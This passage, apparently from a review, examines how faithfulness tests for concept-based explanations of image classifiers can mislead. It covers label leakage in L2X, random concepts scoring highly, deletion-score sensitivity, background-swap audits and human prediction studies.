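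Explanations that encode the label occur in practice. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that jointly train a selector network, which picks the pixels that supposedly matter, and a predictor network, which labels the image from those pixels alone. With one such method, L2X, the predictor labeled handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, so the selector had in effect classified the digit and passed the label to the predictor through the pixel's position.

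To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on randomly chosen pixels, so that it could not learn to infer the digit from which pixels were chosen. Given L2X's pixels, the evaluator was right only 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. They also designed a method, REAL-X, whose predictor is also trained on randomly chosen pixels. Given REAL-X's pixels, that predictor was right 93.8% of the time and the separate evaluator 86.7%.

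The problem also appeared on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% with the separate evaluator. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 of the X-rays, and on average they placed REAL-X first and L2X last.

Jethani and colleagues also point out that training a new predictor on the selected pixels would not reveal the code, because the new predictor could learn it too. The logistic regression in PACE's test is such a predictor, so a high score shows that the weights contain the label, but not whether it got there through the concepts.

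### Random concepts that score 98%

If a test trains its own model, that model can also make up for meaningless concepts. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, demonstrated this by running the tests on an explanation known to be correct and on two altered versions of it. They took the correct explanation from the classifier's last layer, which has one weight vector per class. Each vector's direction served as a concept, and its length as the concept's importance. The first altered version had random importances, and the second had random directions as well. A sound test should give the correct explanation a perfect score, the first altered version a lower one, and the second the lowest.

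They applied three tests to a convolutional network that recognises 101 kinds of object. One test, from the ConceptSHAP method, trains a small network to rebuild the internal vector from the concept scores. Another, from a factorisation method called ICE, rebuilds the vector without any training. Both then pass the rebuilt vector through the classifier's last layer. The third, called SURF, is Kumar and Ahuja's own. It computes each class score directly as a weighted sum:

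ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik·c_k(h; V_i)

Here h is the internal vector, c_k is the amount of concept k in it, V_i is the set of concepts for class i, and α_ik is the importance of concept k to that class. SURF compares the weighted sum's results for all classes with the classifier's own. One of its error measures is ½Σ_i|p_i − p̂_i|, where p_i is the classifier's probability for class i and p̂_i is the probability from the weighted sum. The first three rows of the table give the share of images that kept their original label.

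| Test | The layer's own weights | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Rebuilt vector | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF, same label | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, error in probabilities | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Random concepts scored 97.6% with the trained network, and the correct ones scored 9.0%. This is probably because many random directions together preserve most of the information in a vector, and a network with a million adjustable values can learn to recover it. A logistic regression is less flexible, but it could benefit from random directions in the same way. Wang and colleagues compared PACE with five methods, none of them random, so their table doesn't show how well 100 random directions would do.

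The rebuilt-vector test never uses the importances, so an explanation could rank the concepts in any order and still score 100%. Checking only the winning label isn't enough either. In the SURF rows, 97.5% of the labels were still right with random importances, although the probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error in the probabilities, at 0.195. CRAFT's error was 0.878, even though its weighted sum gave the right label for 90.6% of the images. This can happen if the weighted sum gives the classes nearly equal scores. For example, if the classifier is certain of a class and the weighted sum gives it a probability of 12%, the error is 0.88, but the class can still rank first among 101. In another test, a vision transformer estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces.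 The sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the transformer's by 3.7 years on average, and another method's estimates differed by 32.6 years.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the classifier. This may be too strong, because SURF treats every importance as a coefficient in a sum, and some of the methods define importance differently. CRAFT's importances, for example, are Sobol indices, which ignore the sign of a concept's effect. A large SURF error therefore means that a reader can't add up the reported importances to get the class scores, which is a defect, but a narrower one than being unfaithful to the classifier.

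A perfect SURF score doesn't make an explanation useful. The last layer's weights score perfectly, but they consist of one unnamed direction per class. Kumar and Ahuja therefore advise pairing the score with a study of whether people understand the concepts. SURF also requires a linear step from the concepts to the class scores, so it can't test concepts in the patch embeddings of a standard vision transformer.

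### Inserting and deleting concepts

Concept insertion and deletion change the classifier's internal vectors, so they don't require training a new model. Insertion adds concepts in order of importance and measures how well the original prediction returns. Deletion removes them in the same order and measures how much the prediction worsens. Akash and colleagues score both so that higher is better. They compared their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), with three others on two convolutional networks, one for 500 ImageNet classes and one for 364 kinds of place. "Same label" is the share of images that keep their label when the rebuilt vector replaces the original.

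| Method | ImageNet: same label | Insertion | Deletion | Places: same label | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.994 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.995 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

The methods preserve nearly the same number of labels, but they differ a lot in deletion. FACE does best on deletion, probably because it fits its concepts to the classifier's output as well as to the internal vectors. LAD has the advantage that its concepts have names.

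Those names come from the "language anchor", the CLIP scores that LAD uses as fixed amounts of each concept when it learns the concept vectors. Akash and colleagues removed the anchor and let the method learn the amounts too. All the labels still survived, and insertion fell only from 0.973 to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the phrases guide the method towards directions that the classifier uses.

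The comparison shows that two sets of concepts can preserve every label and still behave very differently under deletion, but not that the right words made the difference. The anchor may simply concentrate most of the evidence for a class in a few concepts, whatever their names. Without it, the evidence may be spread over many of the 25 concepts, so that removing the top few changes little. Anchoring LAD to phrases from an unrelated class would separate the effect of the words from the effect of fixing the amounts.

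An extreme example shows why concentration matters. If the only concept for "cat" is the average internal vector of cat images, every cat photograph is rebuilt as a multiple of that average. The classifier presumably labels this average "cat", so the label stays the same. Inserting the concept restores the prediction immediately, and deleting it leaves nothing. The explanation would therefore do well on all three measures, even though it describes every cat photograph as "average cat".

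Medical images give deletion scores at both ends of the range. On photographs of the retina, LAD scored 0.954 and the next-best method scored 0.863. LAD also came first on photographs of skin lesions, but scored only 0.418. Its concepts mostly marked the edge of a lesion and the skin around it, rather than the pigment pattern inside that a dermatologist would examine. Akash and colleagues think the classifier relies on the interior, so removing concepts at the edge leaves its evidence intact. But the rebuilt vectors preserved every label, so the 25 concepts together must contain that evidence. The score may therefore also be low because the evidence is spread over many concepts, or because the ranking puts the wrong ones first.

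Deletion scores also depend on what replaces the deleted concept. Kumar and Ahuja object that setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely and may affect other concepts. Setting it to zero can also create an internal vector unlike any that the classifier produces from real images, and the classifier's response to such a vector may mean little. Roberts and colleagues found that changes to internal vectors stay closer to real data than changes to pixels do, which makes this last problem smaller but doesn't remove it.

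Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, measured how much a heatmap's score depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers and deleted the pixels that the heatmaps highlighted. In their version of the score, lower is better. When they replaced the pixels with zeros, a small vision transformer explained through its attention weights scored 0.211, and the other three networks, explained with Grad-CAM, scored 0.432 to 0.525. When they used a blurred image instead, the order reversed. When they used the same black-box explanation method for every network, the scores were all about 0.1.

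Jia and colleagues conclude that a deletion score depends on the combination of network, explanation method and whatever replaces the deleted content. They didn't test concepts, but deleting a concept involves the same three choices. A score of 0.9 for one method on one network therefore can't be compared with 0.8 for another method on a different network.

### Two scores for CRAFT

CRAFT's "faithfulness" is between 0.00 and 0.01 on the three photograph collections in PACE's experiment, which is no better than guessing. Its "accuracy" in the experiment by Akash and colleagues is 0.976. Both numbers can be correct because they measure different things.

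In PACE's test, one regression has to predict the label of any image from its 100 weights, so concept 1 must mean the same thing in every image. CRAFT learns a separate concept bank for each class, so concept 1 might be sea in the albatross bank and red feathers in the cardinal bank. If the weights from all the banks go into the same 100 columns, a weight of 0.6 in the first column could mean sea or red feathers. Wang and colleagues don't describe how they combined the banks, so this explanation is partly an inference, but it would account for a score at the level of guessing.

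Including the bank's identity as an input to the regression would not be a fair solution. CRAFT normally uses the predicted class's bank, so the regression could predict the label from the bank's identity alone.

Akash and colleagues rebuild an image's internal vector from the concept bank for its class and check whether the label survives. Because the test stays within one class, it doesn't matter what concept 1 means in other classes. The choice of bank also helps preserve the label, since a bank learned only from cats may be unable to rebuild anything that the classifier would label as a dog. A score of 0.976 shows that CRAFT's concepts preserve what the classifier needs to keep the label when given the right bank, but it doesn't show that they could tell the classes apart.

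Kumar and Ahuja's test falls between the two, because it uses each class's own concepts to compute that class's score for every image. They found that concepts learned from one class represent images of other classes poorly, which they give as a main reason for the large errors in the probabilities.

The type of network may also matter. PACE's experiment used a vision transformer, which contains negative numbers that CRAFT's factorisation can't represent. Kumar and Ahuja left CRAFT out of their own vision transformer test for this reason. The 0.01 may therefore partly reflect an adaptation that CRAFT was not designed for, and it is weak evidence about how CRAFT performs on convolutional networks.

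### Deletion in a vision transformer

Akash and colleagues also applied LAD to ViT-Base on the same 500 ImageNet classes. They replaced the patch embeddings in the second-to-last layer with versions rebuilt from 25 concepts, left the class token unchanged, and ran the rest of the network. The share of labels that stayed the same and the insertion score were both 0.98, but the deletion score was 0.02.

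They take the 0.98 as evidence that LAD rebuilds the embeddings well, but the deletion score undermines this. If removing the concepts hardly affects the label, the class token must already contain nearly everything the classifier needs. The label would then stay the same even if the reconstruction were bad, and the insertion score would be high before any concepts were inserted. In this setting, none of the three numbers is strong evidence about the concepts.

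The concept maps provide some evidence, most of it unfavourable. In an image of a crocodile, the map for "cold blooded" marked the surrounding rock and water. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "hunting stance" was active all over a photograph of a bear. Only a few concepts defined by colour or texture, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, appeared in the right place. Akash and colleagues present this as a negative result and call for a deletion test that takes the class token into account and for methods that work on the attention leading to that token.

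Lim and colleagues have already run part of such a test. When they turned off all the features of PatchSAE, which rebuilds the class token along with the patches, CLIP's accuracy fell to 0.1%. So deletion can strongly affect a vision transformer if it includes the class token, but this result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the patches. To measure that, one could remove a concept from the patches at an earlier layer, before the class token has gathered most of its information, and let the later layers run. Even this test could underestimate the concept's importance, because the remaining patches might still contain copies of the removed information.

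### Which level each test reaches

All three of PACE's scores use only the image-level weights, so the table contains no evidence about the patch level. If we shuffled the patch assignments within every photograph after computing those weights, the map might show ocean on the bird and feathers in the sky, but every number in the table would stay the same.

The scores also provide little information about the dataset level. Suppose we replaced the weights of "ocean background" and "brown feather" with their sum and their difference. An unrestricted logistic regression could adjust its coefficients and make exactly the same predictions, so we can't use linear faithfulness to determine whether a concept corresponds to one visual element or a mixture of two.

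Insertion and deletion partly test the dataset level, because they depend on the directions of the concept vectors. They also test the order of concept importance within an image. But they add or remove a concept at every position at once, so they don't test which patches it is assigned to. SURF tests each class's concept directions and importances in a layer without patches. Of the tests so far, only the isolation audit of Tomczyk and colleagues examines whether the evidence for a region comes from that region.

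### Images with known concepts

Researchers know what constructed images contain, so they can use them to check an explanation's content directly. The Color dataset would allow this because its four colours and their positions are known, but Wang and colleagues evaluated explanations on it with the same three measures they used for the photographs. A linear faithfulness of 1.00 requires only that the weights separate red and yellow from green and blue, which a single concept could do. A stricter test would compare the weight of the green concept with the green share of the image, and the patch map with the position of the green squares. The published figures show agreement on both for chosen examples but don't give a score over the dataset.

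Roberts and colleagues studied similarity between images rather than labels, but their method can also test explanations of labels. They tested six networks on collages of pictures drawn from ten categories. In each of 3,000 pairs of collages, they removed the shared concepts from one collage, which should make the pair less similar. Cosine similarity fell in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on how many pictures differed.

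The test is easier than "ten known concepts" suggests, because the method only had to recognise ten fixed pictures, one for each category. Roberts and colleagues used one picture per category so that any change in similarity would have a clear cause, but the result therefore doesn't show whether a concept for "horse" would cover other horses.

A linear regression on the importances of 1,500 concepts explained at least 87% of the variation in similarity between pairs of images. Arithmetic alone could produce much of this result. If similarity is a plain dot product, removing concept k from image i lowers it by the amount of k in i times the dot product of k's vector with the other image's vector. These reductions add up to the similarity between the other image and the version of image i rebuilt from the concepts. Any set of vectors that rebuilds the images accurately would therefore pass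 this test, even if the vectors don't correspond to recognisable things. Cosine similarity also corrects for length, but it behaves in much the same way when each concept is a small part of the image's vector.

To tell which concepts a classifier uses, one has to know the rule that produces the label as well as what the images contain. Jethani and colleagues used known rules in an experiment where each example was 11 numbers instead of an image. If the last number was negative, the label depended on numbers 1 and 2, and otherwise on numbers 3 to 6, so this switch mattered in every example. REAL-X selected the switch every time, but INVASE, another method that trains its selector and predictor together, selected it only 41% of the time. INVASE's predictor could infer whether the switch was negative from which other numbers the selector had picked.

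INVASE nevertheless predicted the labels slightly better than REAL-X, with an accuracy of 71.3% compared with 70.1%. Judging the two methods by prediction alone would therefore favor INVASE, even though it usually left out a decisive input. In a bird classifier, the background could be such an input if it determined whether the classifier relied on the wing or the beak. An explanation that listed only the wing or the beak could then predict every label while omitting the background.

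## What people can find out from the three levels

If "ocean background" is a leading concept for the black-footed albatross, an auditor may suspect that the classifier recognises the sea and not the bird. Wang and colleagues call the ocean, the brown feathers and the long wings "crucial for classifying" this species, but they didn't test this by changing any of the three. An auditor can use all three levels of the explanation to decide which concepts to test, but needs an experiment to find out whether the classifier relies on them.

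### An audit of the ocean background

At the dataset level, the auditor learns that the black-footed albatross and the ocean go together. PACE also lists backgrounds for other species, such as rocks and moss for the crested auklet, and grass and branches for the rusty blackbird. CUB has two other species of albatross, so the auditor should compare the ocean's weight across species. Suppose it averages 0.45 for the black-footed albatross, 0.43 for the Laysan albatross and 0.02 for sparrows. The ocean could then help to tell seabirds from songbirds, but it would be of little help in telling these two albatrosses apart.

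The image-level weights show which photographs are mostly ocean. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species. Suppose 21 of the albatross photographs have a high ocean weight, and the classifier labels 20 of them correctly but only 4 of the other 8. The classifier seems to rely on the ocean, but it could be relying on the long wings instead, since an albatross on land often sits with them folded.

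*VISLIX* (2025) presents a tool that looks for groups of errors. One of its tests used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water. In one group of landbirds, the classifier was right only 19.4% of the time and tended to label the birds as waterbirds. The tool identified the water background as the likely cause, but this is a hypothesis, because it is based on what the images have in common.

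The patch-level assignments show where the ocean is, and so which region to change. They can also show that a concept's name is misleading, for example if "ocean background" covers the dark underside of the bird. Erasing those patches would remove part of the albatross, so it is safer to use a hand-drawn outline of the bird for the experiment.

The three levels cannot show that the classifier depends on the ocean. Suppose two classifiers share every layer except the classification layer, and one relies on the long wing while the other relies on the ocean. If every albatross photograph in the collection contains both, the two classifiers give the same labels. PACE then receives the same embeddings, attention weights and labels from both, so nothing in its input could make its explanations differ at any level. Distinguishing the classifiers requires a photograph that contains one cue without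 the other, such as an albatross on a beach with no ocean in view.

### Changing the background

An auditor can create such photographs by cutting out the bird and pasting it onto a new background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this with Waterbirds, swapping each background for the opposite type while leaving the bird's pixels unchanged.

Pasting may itself disturb the classifier, so the experiment needs a control. Suppose the albatross score exceeds the next-highest class score by an average of 6.0 in the original photographs, 5.5 when the bird is pasted onto a different stretch of sea, and 2.0 when it is pasted onto a beach. Pasting then lowers this margin by 0.5, and replacing sea with beach lowers it by another 3.5. The classifier depends on the ocean for much of its margin, even though an average photograph would keep its label with the beach background. Pasting a blackbird over the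 sea would test whether the ocean alone raises the albatross score.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar control for single patches. To test whether the part of the picture where a feature is most active matters, it blurs that patch, then the 3 by 3 block around it, and compares the results with those from blurring a random patch and a random block. A separate test suppresses the feature inside the network to check whether the feature itself matters.

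*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) replaced image backgrounds with white and found that a network may still encode a concept after its pixels are removed, apparently by inferring it from the rest of the image. For example, a photo of an albatross on a white background could still activate the concept "ocean background". The auditor should therefore recompute the concept's weight after the edit. If the weight has barely fallen, a small change in the classifier's score doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on the internal concept.

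An edit inside the network avoids this problem. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reduced a "blue feathers" feature for a photograph of a blue jay, and the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a mostly grey bird. This is direct evidence that the prediction can depend on the feature, but a single photograph doesn't show how often it does.

### Artefacts in medical images

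Researchers have used concepts to find unwanted cues and then tested how much those cues matter. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a classifier with filters that responded to watermarks on pictures of safes. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant of these filters, one after another, and found that they helped the classifier but weren't decisive. In another case, the class score fell as the researchers gradually removed a band-aid.

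The clearest recent numbers come from *ICON decomposition* (2026), in which Rane, Simnacher and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks to recognise skin conditions. They added an artefact, the outline of a microscope lens, to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma training images, so the networks learned to rely on it to different degrees.

ICON starts with a list of concepts that people have marked in the images. It divides the variation in a layer's internal vectors among those concepts, the diagnosis, and a remainder that none of them explains. When two concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared variation to the one that contributes more. As one artefact became more common in the training data, its share of the importance assigned to nine artefacts and nine diagnoses rose from about 0% to 43% at the network's output.

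People can also compare layers. The early layers of a network trained on images without the lens still encoded it because it was in the test images, but it had almost disappeared by the last few layers. In a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images, the lens kept a large share all the way to the output.

Rane and colleagues then tested the clean network on images in which the lens and melanoma increasingly occurred together. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers, while a linear classifier trained to detect the lens gave it up to 12%. An audit of the albatross could go wrong in the same way, since a concept can seem important merely because it appears with the class in the audit images.

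This study confirms that a concept method can track a cue whose influence the researchers control. The lens was already on the list, so the study doesn't show that the method would have found it if it hadn't been listed. PACE doesn't need a list, so it could reveal a cue that nobody had thought of. ICON could then test that cue, provided that the images include albatrosses without sea and sea without albatrosses. If the two always occur together, any division of the shared variation between them is arbitrary.

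### Predicting what a classifier will do

An audit also depends on whether people understand the explanation. One way to test this is to ask them to predict the classifier's answers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online. Participants studied five images with explanations, then predicted the classifier's output on seven new ones, and control groups provided a baseline. Heatmaps were enough for spotting a simple bias but of little use in more complex cases. This limitation was one reason for developing CRAFT, which did significantly better than earlier methods in two of the three scenarios in its own human tests.

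*VisionLogic* (2025) uses a similar design. One group studies images with explanations, a control group studies them without, and both then predict the model's answers from images alone. Removing the explanations for the test is useful because an explanation can reveal the label.

*Keeping Parts Honest* cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. In its own pilot study, 33 participants looked at explanations of how a model classified bird images from CUB. They picked the true species from four candidates and predicted the model's decision.

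| Explanation | Predicted the model's decision | Picked the true species |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.4% | 40.4% |
| ProtoViT | 46.5% | 39.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| IsoPartFormer (isolated parts) | 51.5% | 43.4% |

People predicted the model's output best with explanations based on isolated parts, but the lead over Grad-CAM is uncertain. The percentages are all consistent with 99 answers per method, or three per participant, which would mean 51 correct predictions with isolated parts and 38 with Grad-CAM. Even if every answer were independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 27 percentage points. The paper reports a significant difference only from PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02), whose users picked the true species about as often as they would have by guessing.

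IsoPartFormer, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer are also separate classifiers, so they differ in more than their explanations, and one may be easier to predict than another. The result is encouraging for isolated parts, but it can't show that isolation is what helped.

### Recognising and judging concepts

Other studies test whether people can make sense of the concepts. Limpijankit and colleagues had six art historians, all members of the research team, judge the concepts in their study of artistic style. For each of 128 concepts, three of the historians rated from 1 to 5 how well 24 example pieces formed a single idea. The majority rating was at least 3 for 93 concepts (73%), but 4 or 5 for only 60 (47%). Agreement among the raters was moderate.

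In a second test, the historians studied 50 artworks, each with three concepts. The model strongly associated half of the 150 concepts with their artworks, and the other half were random. The historians didn't know which were which. They judged 29% of the model's concepts irrelevant to its prediction, compared with over 90% of the random ones.

This is good evidence that the concepts make sense to experts, but relevance to an expert is a poor measure of faithfulness. The model linked trees and forests to Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. If it relies on trees, an accurate explanation should list them, even though experts would then rate it as less relevant. Such disagreements may be the most useful part of the result for an auditor, since they point to cues worth testing, like the sea behind the albatross.

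Elisha and colleagues tested whether people can connect a region of one image with a concept shared by many. They showed 58 participants an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class it matched. Participants could choose up to three. If one correct choice were enough to succeed, picking three at random would work 60% of the time, so the scoring rule matters. Success would also show only that people can follow the explanation, not that they can predict the classifier's output.

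### Whether three levels help more than one

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) comes close to comparing levels. It presents a classifier whose class scores are exact sums of concept contributions, and reports a study in which 38 volunteers rated how interpretable the concepts were. One group saw ten example images of each concept, and another saw the same images with maps of where the concept was. The maps raised ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 on a five-point scale. The largest gain, 3.0 points, was for a concept that turned out to be "background".

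That gain makes sense because ten photographs of seabirds all show both a bird and the sea, and only a map shows which of the two the concept refers to. But the 38 raters were split into ten groups, so each average comes from about four people. The published comparison also covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps. Concepts selected for a low score tend to score higher the next time anyway, so the maps may account for only part of the gain.

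The art historians' study offers another partial comparison, since it compares the concepts themselves and not what people can do with them. One historian sorted the concepts by theme and found that those learned from whole pictures most often just reflected a style, while those learned from small pieces mostly reflected content or form. Because "looks Baroque" does little to explain the label "Baroque", the concepts from small pieces gave more specific reasons.

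Neither study, nor the pilot with 33 participants, compares how well people predict the classifier when some see one level and others see all three. IsoPartFormer's explanations combine regions, contributions and matching parts from training images, while Grad-CAM shows only a heatmap, so any benefit could come from one of these elements or from the different classifier. Wang and colleagues tested PACE without human participants. They object that earlier work relied on subjective ratings of usefulness. A prediction test avoids this problem because it counts correct answers.

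The case for showing people all three levels is therefore based on what each level contains, not on evidence that people understand more. Extra detail could even hinder understanding, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised a smaller share of the concepts in a photograph when the list was longer. To test this directly, researchers could explain the same classifier to several groups, show each group a different set of levels, and ask people what label the classifier will choose after the background changes. They would need about 220 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the pilot's 13 points.
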